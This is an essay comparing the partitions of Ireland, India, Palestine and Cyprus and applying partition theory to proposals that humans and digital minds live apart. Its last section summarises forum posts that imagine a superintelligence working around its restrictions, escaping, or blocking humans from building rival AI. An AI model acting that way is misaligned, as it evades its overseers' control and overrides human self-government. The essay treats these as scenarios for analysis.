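# Partition as a way to separate hostile populations: what India, Ireland, Palestine and Cyprus suggest for humans and digital minds

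## What partition is, and the four cases in outline

Partition is the division of a territory between populations that both regard some or all of it as home. In the twentieth century governments proposed it several times as a remedy for fighting between national or religious communities. Britain divided Ireland after the First World War and India after the Second, and the United Nations voted to divide Palestine in 1947. A Turkish invasion split Cyprus in 1974. All four cases bear on whether dividing two populations that cannot live safely under one government brings peace. Scholars still disagree, partly because nobody can observe what would have happened without the new border.

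A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware, whether an AI system or an emulation of a human brain, and may have interests of its own. Some writers propose that humans and digital minds live under separate governments in separate places, because neither side could be sure of its safety under a shared government. The partitions of the twentieth century are the closest precedents for this proposal, although they involved only humans.

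### Partition, secession and older divisions

The definition that best distinguishes partition from similar changes is the political scientist Brendan O'Leary's (2006), in *Debating Partition*: a "fresh political border cut through at least one community's national homeland". A border is fresh if it did not previously mark off a political unit. In secession, by contrast, an already recognised unit, such as a province, leaves along its existing boundary. Pakistan's history includes both. In 1947 a new line through the provinces of Punjab and Bengal helped to create it, and in 1971 its eastern wing broke away as Bangladesh along a boundary that already existed.

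Because the definition uses the word "homeland", it depends on what people believe about the land. Only one community has to see the territory as a whole for a line through it to count as a partition. Irish nationalists thought of the entire island as their country, so the border of the 1920s was a partition even though it followed old county boundaries and many unionists welcomed it. In a later version of the essay, O'Leary adds that partition is meant to resolve conflict, and he excludes small adjustments that don't affect where anyone lives, such as those that follow a shift in a river's course.

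In *Partitions*, the historians Arie Dubnov and Laura Robson distinguish modern partition from older imperial divisions of land. In a modern partition, the departing or supervising power divides a territory and at the same time hands real authority to local populations that it has newly defined as nations. The governments left in place afterwards are the successor states. The partitions of Poland in the late eighteenth century were of the older kind, because Russia, Prussia and Austria divided the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth among themselves and absorbed the pieces.

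Partition also differs from self-rule inside a single state, and British officials in Palestine compared the two. The historian Laila Parsons explains in *The Secret Testimony of the Peel Commission (Part II)* that "cantonization" would have given Jewish and Arab districts some autonomy but not sovereignty, without transferring any people. Partition meant two sovereign states, each with as uniform a population as possible, and the transfer of a large number of Arabs out of the Jewish one.

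### The four cases

**Ireland, 1920–25.** From the 1880s most Irish voters, mostly Catholic, wanted self-government, while a Protestant minority concentrated in the north-east wanted to stay under the parliament in London. In December 1920, during a guerrilla war between Irish republicans and British forces, that parliament passed the Government of Ireland Act, which set up one devolved legislature in Belfast for six counties and another in Dublin for the other twenty-six. Nationalists ignored the Dublin body and fought on until a truce in 1921. The treaty that followed made the twenty-six counties the Irish Free State, a self-governing dominion that became a republic in 1949. The six counties stayed in the United Kingdom as Northern Ireland. A civil war in the Free State ended in 1923, and the governments did not settle the exact border until the end of 1925.

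**India, 1947.** British India had a Hindu majority, a large Muslim minority and a smaller Sikh population concentrated in the Punjab. The Indian National Congress, whose leaders included Jawaharlal Nehru, wanted a single state after independence. From 1940, the Muslim League under Muhammad Ali Jinnah argued that Muslims were a separate nation, though historians disagree about whether Jinnah at first meant this as a demand or a bargaining position. Killings in Calcutta in 1946 helped persuade Britain to leave early. Nehru, Jinnah and the last viceroy, Louis Mountbatten, then agreed on two states, India and Pakistan. A British lawyer, Cyril Radcliffe, drew the border, and the authorities published it two days after independence.

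**Palestine, 1937 and 1947–49.** Britain governed Palestine under a League of Nations mandate that committed it to establishing a "Jewish national home" in a country with an Arab majority. After an Arab revolt began in 1936, a royal commission under Lord Peel recommended separate Arab and Jewish states. A second commission found the plan unworkable, and Britain dropped it. In 1947 the United Nations General Assembly voted for another plan, with 56 per cent of the territory for a Jewish state, 43 per cent for an Arab state and Jerusalem under international authority. Most Zionist leaders accepted the principle of partition, but Palestinian Arab leaders rejected it, and fighting began immediately after the vote. By 1949 Israel held much more land than the plan had allotted it, Egypt occupied Gaza, Jordan occupied the West Bank, and the proposed Arab state had not been created.

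**Cyprus, 1963–64 and 1974.** Cyprus became independent from Britain in 1960 as a single republic, with a constitution that divided offices between the Greek Cypriot majority and the Turkish Cypriot minority. The arrangement broke down in fighting in December 1963. Many Turkish Cypriots withdrew into enclaves, and United Nations peacekeepers arrived in 1964. In July 1974 Greek officers and their Cypriot allies staged a coup aimed at union with Greece. Turkey then invaded and took more than a third of the island. Most Greek Cypriots in the north fled south, and most Turkish Cypriots in the south moved north. Turkish Cypriot leaders declared a northern state in 1983, which only Turkey recognises. Cyprus is therefore a de facto partition, which exists in practice without international recognition, while India's was de jure because it produced a new state that other governments recognised.

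In the table, the displacement figures for India and Palestine and the upper range of deaths for India come from Dubnov and Robson. The other numbers are rounded from commonly cited estimates.

| Case | Populations beforehand | Displaced | Estimated deaths | Border in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | About 4.4 million, three-quarters Catholic | Tens of thousands; disputed | About 500 in the north, 1920–22; over 2,000 across the island, 1917–21 | Open land border between the United Kingdom and the Republic of Ireland |
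| India | About 390 million, two-thirds Hindu and a quarter Muslim | About 15 million | 1–2 million; some older estimates are near 200,000 | Recognised for most of its length; a military line divides disputed Kashmir |
| Palestine | About 1.2 million Arabs and 600,000 Jews | About 750,000 Palestinian Arabs | Thousands on each side | No agreed border between Israel and a Palestinian state |
| Cyprus | About 440,000 Greek Cypriots and 105,000 Turkish Cypriots | About 25,000 in 1963–64; 200,000 or more in 1974 | About 500 in 1963–64; several thousand in 1974 | Ceasefire lines and a United Nations buffer zone |

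The death totals are rough and do not all measure the same thing. The Irish figure varies severalfold depending on whether it covers only the violence around the new border or the whole war against Britain. Dubnov and Robson think the full toll in India will never be known. Even on the lowest estimate, more people died in India than in the other three cases combined.

The line dividing Cyprus still needs constant supervision. In January 2026 the Security Council voted to keep its peacekeeping force on the island until 31 January 2027 and condemned continuing violations of the military status quo (United Nations, 2026). The force had made more than 15,000 ground patrols in the period covered by that month's report on the mission (United Nations, 2026). Formal settlement talks had still not resumed in mid-November, when the Secretary-General was trying to restart them before leaving office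 at the end of December (Cyprus Mail, 2026).

### An idea that travelled through the British Empire

Dubnov and Robson argue that the idea of partition is only about a century old. The First World War broke up the Ottoman and Habsburg empires, and the peacemakers tried to replace them with nation-states. This gave the categories "majority" and "minority" legal and political weight. Governments came to treat people on the wrong side of a border as a problem to manage, either by signing treaties to protect minorities or by moving the people. In 1923, at Lausanne, the League of Nations endorsed a compulsory exchange of populations between Greece and Turkey.

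Britain and France ruled more territory in those years than ever before, and they faced nationalist movements across it. Dubnov and Robson read partition as a way for them to concede self-government, in the new language of national rights, while keeping influence over the results. Ireland was partitioned first, and when the fighting there died down, officials in London took this for success and the Irish settlement became a precedent.

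The clearest evidence for the argument is the movement of particular people. Peel had been Secretary of State for India. According to Palquest, two of the other commissioners were Laurie Hammond, a former governor of Assam, and Morris Carter, who had chaired a commission on land in Kenya. Reginald Coupland, the academic member, was a professor of colonial history at Oxford who had studied Ireland, India, South Africa and Quebec. Men and methods also moved through the police, as Britain recruited former members of the Black and Tans, the force notorious for its conduct in Ireland, to help put down the Palestinian revolt.

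Parsons examines in more detail how the commission reached its recommendation, using secret testimony that Britain's National Archives released only recently. In the transcripts, Coupland presses the idea of partition and the Zionist leader Chaim Weizmann asks for time to think, whereas earlier work had credited Weizmann with steering Coupland towards it. The detailed case came from Douglas Harris, an irrigation and development officer in the Palestine government, who brought a map and answered questions on ports, customs, electricity and the transfer of Arabs. His evidence on partition is five times as long as any other witness's. Coupland suggested that the scheme would also cure the country's over-centralised administration, and Harris agreed: "There would be no government to decentralize." Parsons concludes that the officials wanted to end a badly run mandate at least as much as to satisfy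 anyone living under it.

Local politicians used the precedents too. In his E-International Relations *Review* of Dubnov and Robson's book, the political scientist Carter Johnson gives the example of Jinnah, who cited Ireland to make Pakistan look legitimate. India also influenced plans for Palestine. The Peel Commission studied Britain's 1905 division of Bengal, which Britain had reversed by 1911, and criticism from within India reportedly helped defeat the commission's plan.

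The purpose of partition changed over time. In Harvard International Review's *Re-examining Historical Partitions*, an interview from June 2025, Dubnov says that British thinkers between the wars expected the divided parts to stay within the empire, governing themselves without full sovereignty. Some expected the division to be temporary. One architect of partition in the Middle East compared the two peoples to schoolchildren who keep fighting and need separate rooms until they grow up. Coupland still thought the separation temporary ten years after the event. By 1947 Britain was exhausted and short of money, and partition had become a quick way out. But British officials spent decades studying how to divide Palestine, then declined to do it themselves. In India, as Chester (2016) points out in *A High Iron Railing*, they resisted even discussing partition before carrying it out in haste.

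How much of this was Britain's doing is less clear than the book's introduction makes it sound. Dubnov and Robson call partition a fundamentally imperial idea and deny that it arose from local ethnic conflict. In the interview Dubnov is more careful, and I think more persuasive for it is not needed to see why:

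## The arguments for and against separating hostile groups

British officials adopted partition largely to get out of territories they no longer wanted to govern. Scholars developed a fuller case for it in the 1990s, when Yugoslavia broke up in war and Western governments had to decide whether to hold Bosnia together. Advocates argue that two communities that would both prefer peace can still go to war out of fear if neither can rely on a state to protect it, so they are safer apart. Opponents reply that the prospect of a new border frightens people into fighting, and that governments have often divided countries before seriously trying anything else.

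### How fear can start a war

In a security dilemma, each group's steps to protect itself make the other group less safe. Theorists of international relations developed the idea for states, which have no higher authority to call on when a neighbour threatens them. The political scientist Barry Posen applied it to ethnic and religious groups living where an empire had collapsed in *The Security Dilemma and Ethnic Conflict* (1993).

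The sequence begins when the central state fails. Police and soldiers no longer protect everyone, so each group has to judge for itself, with little evidence, whether its neighbours are dangerous. New groups own few tanks or aircraft. Their strength depends mostly on how many people they can call up and how hard those people will fight, so solidarity makes them stronger. When one community rallies its members and publishes a heroic version of its past, it may only want to feel secure, but its neighbours see an army forming. Neither side can show peaceful intentions by its choice of forces, because the same riflemen can guard a village or burn the next one. Both then look for guidance in history, much of which survives as oral tradition that politicians retell to win support, and each group ends up assuming the worst.

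Mixed settlement adds to the danger. Part of one group often lives in what Posen calls islands, surrounded by the other group. An island may be unable to withstand a siege, so the group's members elsewhere may conclude that only a fast attack can save it. The people surrounding the island may see its residents as a fifth column.

Under these conditions, striking first is an advantage. Groups build governments and armies at different speeds, so one that is temporarily ahead has a reason to fight before the others catch up. Locally, a few armed men can terrorise an unarmed village. Neither side has enough fighters to guard all its own villages, so each attacks the other's instead. Outside peacemakers unintentionally add to the incentive to attack, because a United Nations ceasefire usually freezes the front lines and so protects whatever the attacker has taken.

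Each group feels safe only where its own people live alone, so it drives the others out, and every expulsion confirms the fears of the victims' kin. Posen accepts that hatred and ambition exist, but he thinks very little of either is necessary for this to happen.

Posen's main example is Croatia. During the Second World War, a Croatian regime installed by Nazi Germany murdered Serbs in huge numbers, and he cites an estimate of nearly 500,000 Serb dead in Yugoslavia as a whole. In 1990 a new Croatian government redefined the republic's Serbs as a minority, asked them for a loyalty oath and began replacing Serb police with Croats. By October the Yugoslav army had seized the heavy weapons of Croatia's territorial defence force. Serbia now had a large military lead but expected it to shrink. The Croats expected an attack and hurried their preparations, and war began in 1991.

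Posen contrasted this with Russia and Ukraine, where he thought war less likely. About 12 million Russians lived in Ukraine, but mostly in large blocks near the border or the coast, where Russia could come to their aid later if it had to. Neither people remembered being massacred by the other, although Posen worried about how Ukrainians would come to explain the famine of the early 1930s. Soviet nuclear weapons also remained in Ukraine, and he warned that removing them could make Russia bolder and Ukraine more nationalistic. Ukraine had given them up by 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded on a far larger scale in 2022. In Posen's theory, mixed populations are only one of several sources of danger, and the balance of military power can matter as much.

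He suggests that groups heading toward conflict compare and try to reconcile their versions of history, that outside powers warn new states not to expect sympathy if they abuse a minority and then start losing a war, and that in some cases outsiders arm the weaker side. If these measures fail, he expects peace to require large numbers of foreign troops for a very long time. He does not propose partition, but other scholars drew a more drastic conclusion from his diagnosis.

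### Separation as the remedy

Donald Horowitz, a scholar of ethnic conflict, suggested that if groups can't live together in one mixed state, perhaps they should live apart in several more uniform ones, even if that means moving people (quoted by the political scientist Nicholas Sambanis). Chaim Kaufmann later turned this suggestion into a theory in his 1996 paper *Possible and Impossible Solutions to Ethnic Civil Wars*.

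*What's in a Line?*, a 2009 critical review by Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl, identifies the premises on which the debate depends. One is that war hardens ethnic identities, so that after enough killing hardly anyone will trust a politician from the other side. Another is that ethnic identity is easier to recognise than other loyalties, so a member of the wrong ethnic group can't escape danger by changing sides or keeping quiet, as a supporter of the wrong party could. If a power-sharing government breaks down, people living among the other group are at risk simply for who they are. Since everyone knows this, nobody can safely disarm, and Posen's spiral can restart at any time.

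Kaufmann concluded that a stable end to an ethnic civil war requires the two populations to live in separate, defensible areas. At first he thought an autonomous region behind a defensible line would work as well as a new state, but Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl note that he later came to think legal sovereignty was also necessary.

Kaufmann (1998) argued in *When All Else Fails* that hostile groups should be separated only in the most extreme cases, when massive violence is almost certain and separation is the lesser evil. He also argued that ethnic wars separate populations whatever governments decide, so outsiders can only choose between organising the movement of people and leaving them to flee under fire. John Mearsheimer and Robert Pape had made much the same argument about Bosnia in 1993, when militias were already driving people out of towns.

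O'Leary calls this reasoning historicist, meaning that it treats one outcome as inevitable. Some wars do segregate people, but that doesn't mean every segregated country must break up. He also doubts that Kaufmann keeps to his own limit. He argues that the theory, read closely, recommends partition wherever mixed populations are capable of massacring each other, which is true almost everywhere. Even on the narrower reading, somebody has to judge in advance whether mass killing is nearly certain, and the theory gives no reliable way to do so.

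Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl also object that Kaufmann and his followers make the danger depend mainly on how populations are mixed inside a country. But two countries with the same proportions of each group can differ greatly in risk if one has large uniform districts and the other has mixed streets. In Posen's original account, a powerful state nearby can also deter attacks on its kin. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl think this happened in Cyprus, where Turkey's threat to invade in 1964 restrained the fighting while the populations were still partly mixed. In their view, intervention by Greece and then Turkey set off the catastrophe of 1974, not the settlement pattern.

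### Sovereignty instead of demography

A second argument for partition concerns the political status of the rebel region and has little to do with where each group lives. Chapman and Roeder (2007), in *Partition as a Solution to Wars of Nationalism*, compare four outcomes of civil wars in which one side wanted its own state. The sides can return to a unitary government. The rebel region can have autonomy inside the old state, govern itself behind a ceasefire line without recognition (de facto separation), or become a recognised sovereign state. Chapman and Roeder use "partition" only for the last outcome.

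Their central question is how many decisions the former enemies still have to make together. Under autonomy they share many, including taxes, cabinet seats and senior appointments, and any of these can turn into a quarrel over which government has the right to decide. In the last years of the Soviet Union, for example, disputes about economic reform turned into disputes about the powers of Moscow and the republics. Two sovereign states have far fewer decisions to make together, because they don't need to agree on each other's taxes or officials, though they still have to deal with each other over matters such as border control.

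Sovereignty also makes it harder to restart a conflict. Inside one country, a discontented side can bring crowds into the capital, withhold revenue or paralyse the parliament. Each step takes little effort or risk, so a conflict can escalate gradually into violence. Across an international border, the remaining options, such as a blockade or an invasion, take far more effort and risk from the start. Chapman and Roeder point out that after 1991 Moscow found it much harder to stage demonstrations in Vilnius or Tbilisi.

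Chapman and Roeder add two further effects of partition. They argue that people in the remaining part of the old state gradually stop thinking of the lost territory as theirs, and they believe most Russian politicians did so with the other Soviet republics during the 1990s. The two new states also build visible defences, so neither expects an easy victory. Chapman and Roeder concede that such a large change of institutions also makes it harder to predict who would win a new war, which makes miscalculation more likely. Giving all four effects equal weight, they rank partition as least likely to lead to renewed conflict and autonomy as most likely. The rates of renewed violence in their data on civil wars since 1945 follow the same order, although other scholars dispute how they classified the cases.

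Chapman and Roeder limit their claim to conflicts between rival projects for a state. They say that other arrangements may work better where groups compete to control the same government, as Hutus and Tutsis did. They don't call partition good in itself. They also think half-measures can be worse than none, so they disagree with diplomats who offer autonomy as a compromise.

The two theories lead to different conclusions about Cyprus. Kaufmann considers the division of 1974 a success because it separated the two communities almost completely. Chapman and Roeder consider it a de facto separation that lacks the sovereignty they think keeps the peace, since only Turkey recognises the northern state. India's partition did the reverse, giving both states full sovereignty but leaving very large minorities in place. Evidence that supports one theory may therefore count against the other, and a writer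 who cites every quiet border as proof that partition works is combining two claims, that separating populations keeps the peace and that sovereignty does.

Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl doubt most of the steps in the institutional argument. Losing territory may make a government more determined to recover it. National identities change over decades, if at all, while the risk of a new war is highest in the first few years. Governments have long paid for protests and armed opposition in neighbouring countries, so a border still leaves them ways to interfere without going to war. How well a state can defend itself depends more on terrain and allies than on recognition. In 1997 the unrecognised north of Cyprus, backed by Turkey, frustrated the recognised republic's plan to acquire advanced Russian air-defence missiles. These objections weaken the claim about deterrence more than the claim about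 joint decisions, because a neighbour that may still interfere in a country's tax policy no longer has a vote on it.

### Rules for an acceptable partition

Some writers have asked what would make a partition fair, a question neither theory addresses. In 1984 the political scientist Arend Lijphart set three conditions. All the affected groups should negotiate the division, with no outside power imposing it. They should divide land and resources fairly. The resulting states should have uniform populations, or at least much less mixed ones than the country they replace.

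Consent is the hardest of these to obtain. O'Leary thinks agreement is almost impossible when a new border would move people or transfer the land they live on, because many of those who lose by it will reject it even if leaders sign. In the 1947 vote on dividing the Punjab, the outcome depended heavily on the procedure. Mountbatten had the provincial legislators meet in two sections, one for the Muslim-majority districts and one for the rest, and a simple majority in either section was enough to divide the province. The Muslim-majority section voted against division by 69 to 27, and the other section voted for it by 50 to 22. Overall, members opposed division by 91 to 77, but it went ahead. The result can hardly be called consent, although it was not a vote for a united India, since many of the opponents wanted the whole province to join Pakistan.

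Lijphart's other two conditions are easier to apply, and by O'Leary's figures Bengal came close to meeting them. West Bengal received a little over a third of the land for a little over a third of the people, and a province that had been 56 per cent Muslim and 44 per cent Hindu became two, each with a minority of nearly 30 per cent. Northern Ireland failed the uniformity condition outright, because Catholics made up a larger share of its population than Protestants had of undivided Ireland's.

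Jan and Birgitta Tullberg proposed more detailed rules in 1997. They said the border should leave as few people as possible in the "wrong" state, with equal numbers from each group, and should follow natural features where it can. Under their rules, each state must admit anyone of its own nationality, and each individual may move to the "right" state. Each state may also evict members of the other group.

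The eviction rule drew the strongest criticism. O'Leary calls the transfer rules appalling and points out that they are illegal under international law. They permit expulsion and give governments a reason to carry it out, since a state that empties a district of the other group is only using its right. The border rules also have problems, since equal numbers are not obviously fair when one group is much larger than the other, and what people call a natural border is usually a matter of political taste. O'Leary adds an objection that better rules could not meet. For a community that regards the whole territory as its homeland, discussing procedure is like discussing how they would prefer to be executed, because they object to the division itself.

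### The case against

O'Leary collects seven objections to partition, which fall into four groups. One group concerns right and fairness. Irish, Indian, Palestinian and Cypriot nationalists all held that self-determination belonged to the people of the whole territory, so a minority had no right to split off part of it. O'Leary accepts that this argument fails if the territory contained two nations, but he denies that two nations must mean two states, and he doubts that anyone can be trusted to make the division fairly. Outside powers have their own interests, and in his judgement the dividing lines in Ireland, Palestine and Cyprus unduly favoured the smaller community.

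A larger part of the case concerns violence. Kaufmann treats mixed populations as the cause of the security dilemma and partition as the cure. O'Leary argues that the prospect of partition creates the dilemma, because neighbours who have lived together for generations become a threat once they learn that a border is coming and that whoever holds a district may keep it. He also objects to how Kaufmann counts deaths. Defenders of the division of Cyprus point out that only 12 people died in intercommunal violence from 1974 to 1998, but that figure leaves out the thousands who died in the invasion that created the dividing line. Kaufmann blames the worst killing in Ireland, India and Palestine on the collapse of British authority. O'Leary answers that transferring power to one successor government would have caused less alarm than transferring it to two. That seems plausible for the Punjab, but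 it is as much a guess about what would have happened as Kaufmann's claim is.

The third group of objections concerns what partition leaves behind. New borders alone seldom produce uniform states. O'Leary cites figures showing that national minorities in seven of the European states formed after the First World War fell from 25 per cent of the population in the 1930s to about 7 per cent in the 1970s. Only a small part of that change came from moving borders, and the rest from genocide, expulsion and assimilation. Horowitz, who had wondered whether some groups might do better apart, also thought partition was unlikely to produce uniform states. Partition also cuts through a country's railways, canals and markets. O'Leary argues that in each of the four cases one successor has done clearly better than the other.

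Radha Kumar reached similar conclusions by comparing Ireland, India, Palestine and Cyprus. Writing in *Foreign Affairs* in 1997, soon after the war in Bosnia, she argued that partition had set off further violence and mass flight where its sponsors had presented it as the lesser evil, and that it suited outside powers chiefly because it let them leave. She also thought that it left new states with civil institutions too weak to keep order, so that even those that began as democracies were unlikely to stay democratic. Chapman and Roeder dispute this last point. They find that democracies created by partition have survived about as well as other new democracies, and that income has more to do with their survival than how they were created.

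The remaining objection is that power sharing never had a proper trial. Under power sharing, rival groups govern one state jointly, for instance through guaranteed cabinet seats or vetoes over vital laws. According to O'Leary, most Ulster unionists, the Muslim League and most Zionists were unwilling to try it. They could refuse because Britain had declared that it would not coerce them. Partition was therefore the first resort, even if its sponsors claimed otherwise. Former enemies have shared power even after long wars in Lebanon and, since the 1990s, in Northern Ireland, although both governments have broken down repeatedly.

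The charge is too simple for India. In June 1946 the Muslim League accepted a British plan for a loose federation with a weak central government. It withdrew in July, after Nehru made clear that Congress did not feel bound by the plan's terms. Congress wanted a strong central government and was partly responsible for the plan's failure. The charge doesn't fit Cyprus either, because Cyprus tried power sharing under its 1960 constitution. O'Leary thinks the terms were so generous to Turkish Cypriots that Greek Cypriots were bound to resent them. If so, the collapse of 1963 is evidence against one badly balanced constitution rather than against power sharing in general, though a supporter of partition could fairly ask how many more constitutions a country should try before giving up.

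### Did past partitions separate people too little?

Supporters of partition usually argue that the partitions that went badly did so because they left too many people on the wrong side. They say Northern Ireland had too many Catholics, Pakistan too many Hindus and Sikhs, and Israel too many Arabs. Mearsheimer and Stephen Van Evera criticised the 1995 peace agreement for Bosnia on similar grounds, because it did not divide the country three ways among Muslims, Serbs and Croats.

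O'Leary answers that no evidence could ever count against this argument, because whenever a partition ends in disaster, its defenders can say that the separation should have been more complete. He also thinks this reply shows that the theory requires somebody to move people, since it blames the trouble on people left on the wrong side, and borders alone never sort them completely. By Kaufmann's standard Cyprus is the best of the four partitions, and O'Leary says that is because an army carried out an effective expulsion.

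The charge is fair to the reply as politicians and some scholars use it, but the claim could be made testable. A theorist would have to say beforehand how small a minority must be for the danger to disappear, then check whether partitions that leave minorities below that size stay peaceful more often than those that don't. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl criticize the theory for lacking such a threshold. In *Partition as a Solution to Ethnic Civil War*, Carter Johnson (2010) developed a version of the argument that includes statehood, demography and the balance of power after the war. He had argued in an earlier article that partition keeps the peace only where separation is nearly complete. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl point out that the article compares thorough partitions only with incomplete ones, so it can't show that either kind works better than leaving the country whole.

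### The commitment problem, and why it should be ethnic

The disagreement about power sharing stems from a commitment problem, which is a party's inability to bind itself to keep a bargain once it has grown stronger. Suppose a rebel minority could hold on to a third of a country's government posts by fighting, with great harm to everyone. The majority offers it 40 per cent if it disarms. Both would gain from the deal, but once disarmed, the minority could defend only, say, 10 per cent, and the majority would have a strong incentive to cut its share. The minority can see this coming, so it keeps its guns, and the war goes on or starts again. The majority may be entirely sincere when it makes the offer, but it can't prove how its leaders will behave in five years.

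Separation looks like a solution because each side keeps its own army and never has to trust the other with its safety. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl accept this logic but ask why it should apply only to ethnic groups. Any minority that depends on a state run by its rivals faces the same problem, whether they are divided by language, class or ideology. If separation works for Serbs and Croats, it should also work for communists and their opponents.

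The usual reason given for separating only ethnic groups is that ethnic enemies are easier to identify. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl reply that killers in most civil wars rely on local knowledge, not appearance. They cite Stathis Kalyvas's research on the Greek civil war, in which villagers knew one another's politics so well that changing sides was hardly possible. Another reason given is that non-ethnic enemies can't live apart because they depend on each other economically, as workers and employers do. But ethnic groups are often just as interdependent, and many ideological wars don't divide people by class or profession. China and Taiwan, which separated after a war between communists and nationalists, have avoided full-scale war since 1949. One case proves little, particularly because the American military backs Taiwan, but it suggests that the argument for separation also applies to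 non-ethnic groups.

Chapman and Roeder would disagree with part of this, because they think partition may be irrelevant to most ideological wars, where the parties want to control the whole country and have no separate territory in mind. Their reason concerns aims rather than ethnicity, and it suggests a more useful test, which is whether each side could get what it most wants from a territory of its own. This matters for any proposal to separate humans from digital minds, since they would not be two ethnic groups in the ordinary sense. If the commitment problem is not limited to ethnic conflict, that difference alone is not enough to dismiss the proposal.

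Partition doesn't remove the commitment problem, however. Two sovereign states can't make a binding promise never to attack each other, and theorists first described the security dilemma by studying such states. If one side grows much faster after partition, the weaker side has the same reason to fear the future as a disarmed minority had before it. A good partition can offer a border that is easier to defend than to attack, or an outside power willing to guarantee that border. Without either, separation may only turn a civil war into a war between states.

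### The questions that divide the two sides

On paper the two camps are closer than their language suggests. Kaufmann keeps separation for cases in which massive violence is nearly certain. O'Leary would consider partition only where its advocates can show that it is the best way to prevent genocide or mass expulsion. They disagree mostly about how often such cases arise, whether anyone can recognise them in time, and whether preparing for a partition helps to bring the danger about. Much of that turns on questions of fact:

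- Can anyone draw a border that leaves most people on the side they would choose, by a procedure that both communities accept?
- Does the expectation of a border set off killing, or would the collapse of the old state have caused it anyway?
- Would the people who moved have fled in any case, and do fewer of them die when governments organise the movement?
- Are the minorities who stay behind a lasting source of conflict, and does the answer depend on their numbers or on how the new state treats them?
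- Do the two populations fight less afterwards, once the count includes deaths during the partition itself, wars between the new states and new conflicts inside them?
- Across many civil wars, do divided countries return to war less often than similar countries that stayed whole, and if so, does the credit belong to recognised sovereignty or to the separation of the people?

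## Proposals to give humans and digital minds separate territories

Only a few writers have proposed that humans and digital minds live apart, most of them briefly. Two proposals are posts on LessWrong, an online forum about AI and rationality, and another is a short essay inside a very long work on machine memory. The writers argue from ethics, economics and engineering, and neither post mentions a historical partition. Scholars of partition have written about human groups, so comparing these proposals with Ireland, India, Palestine and Cyprus draws on two separate literatures.

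The case for integration is better developed than the case for separation. Several legal scholars and philosophers argue that digital minds would be safer to live alongside if they could own property, make contracts and go to court in the same society as humans.

### Reserving the Earth for humans

The LessWrong post *Sanctuary for Humans* is more about biased judgement than about war. It supposes that humanity builds advanced AI safely and can then decide what happens to the rest of the universe. Biological humans much like those alive today might spread among the stars, or something stranger might fill the universe, such as digital humans or matter rearranged to compute. The stranger future could be better, but the people choosing would have to consider whether to let something else replace them, and few could do that impartially.

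The proposed remedy is to promise in advance that the Earth, or the whole solar system, will be kept for humans for ever. People who no longer feared for themselves could then judge the rest of the future on its merits. This would set aside very little, since by the post's estimate the reachable universe could contain a septillion star systems (a 1 followed by 24 zeros) and humans would keep one.

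An appendix explains why so much depends on the choice. If digital people need fewer resources than biological people, the same matter and energy could support far more of them. If they also matter as much, a future of digital people might be thousands or millions of times better than one of biological people, and frightened voters might reject it for that reason alone.

The post is only a few paragraphs long and doesn't cover who would guard the wall, what would happen to digital minds already living on Earth, or whether a human who became digital would have to leave. Kaufmann wanted to separate two populations that already feared each other, whereas in the post the stronger side reserves a home for itself before the other side has any power. The promise holds only as long as humans, or machines loyal to them, can enforce it.

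One commenter distinguished between humanity's survival and its control of the future. An AI that cared only slightly about people might leave them a planet and take everything else. This would look the same on a map as the sanctuary in the post, but humans would live there with the AI's permission.

Another exchange concerned a proposal to give every person a share of the universe to shape. A critic objected that if 0.1 per cent of people wanted to do something, such as torture copies of a controversial politician, they could do it in their own share even if 95 per cent strongly opposed it. A respondent accepted that some general laws would have to apply everywhere. Separate territories raise the same difficulty, because a border that stops outsiders from interfering also stops them from rescuing anyone inside. If some laws apply on both sides of the border, neither side is fully sovereign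 and somebody has to enforce those laws.

### Separation without a treaty

*Economic Topology, ASI, and the Separation Equilibrium*, also on LessWrong, predicts that the two populations would separate without anybody drawing a border. Money, talent and computing power would flow to artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than any human, while little of the value it created would return in a form people could use. Its dealings would become too fast and complicated for humans to take part in. It would come to want things that people couldn't use or even understand, which the post gives joke names such as "hyperwaffles".

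The superintelligence would then move to places that suit computers, such as orbital platforms, the deep ocean or asteroids. People would keep trading with one another in food, care, crafts and art. After a few generations, it might seem to them as if superintelligence had never happened. The post compares this arrangement to black holes, the Galápagos Islands and uncontacted tribes.

Given this prediction, the post argues against forcing a superintelligence to stay in the human economy, where it would compete for resources that people need. It might obey the letter of its restrictions while working around them, and if it escaped, it would probably regard humans as hostile. The post recommends agreements not to interfere, channels for settling boundary disputes, and supplies of essential goods that don't depend on the superintelligence. This is close to Chapman and Roeder's reasoning about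 sovereignty, since two sides that make fewer decisions together have less to quarrel about.

Commenters criticized the start of the scenario more than its end. A new superintelligence would start on Earth, using supplies from Earth, and the nearest mine would be easier to reach than the asteroids. One commenter thought it at least as likely that the superintelligence would first block out the Sun for "a year or ten" to gain computing power, and only then learn how to manage without destroying anyone's habitat. The author conceded that separation describes a possible end state but not how to reach it, and that the transition would be extremely dangerous.

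The same commenter asked why anyone should build a superintelligence if the best outcome is that it leaves. The author agreed that people would gain little, and that it would be better to keep AI below the level at which it can improve itself. The post is meant for a world that builds one anyway, which the author thinks will almost certainly happen by accident at some point.

In reply to a question, the author also conceded that the first superintelligence might stop humans from building another if the new one was meant to stay in the human economy and compete with the first. The two sides would therefore need an agreement about what humans may build on their own territory. Such an agreement would seriously limit human self-government, much as the Republic of Cyprus was limited when it could not freely choose its air defences.

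The author argued that fighting over the Earth would be pointless because it holds only about 0.0003 per cent of the solar system's mass and energy. However, nearly all the rest is in the Sun, which is hard to mine. A commenter replied that taking what humans have would hardly count as competition for a superintelligence. If so, the Earth's share of resources matters less than the effort needed to seize them, which could be close to nothing.

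The author named three conditions under which separation would fail, but thinks all three unlikely. The superintelligence might face a shortage early on, before it has found alternatives; it might need an irreplaceable resource that exists only where humans live; or its goals might require the things humans value. An early shortage is the hardest to dismiss, because every AI system built so far depends on power stations, chip factories and land that people also use.

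### Buying empty land, or leaving the planet

Jared Reser, who writes about AI designs modelled on the brain, suggests in an essay headed "Underground Intelligence" that AIs buy the places humans don't want, including land below the surface and surface land that people can't live on. Reser added the essay to *An Artificial Intelligence That Simulates Human Working Memory, Mental Imagery*. AIs would own the land as legal persons or through human representatives, and humans would receive the money. Reser recognises waste heat as a risk. Computers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, which a large underground settlement would have to get rid of.

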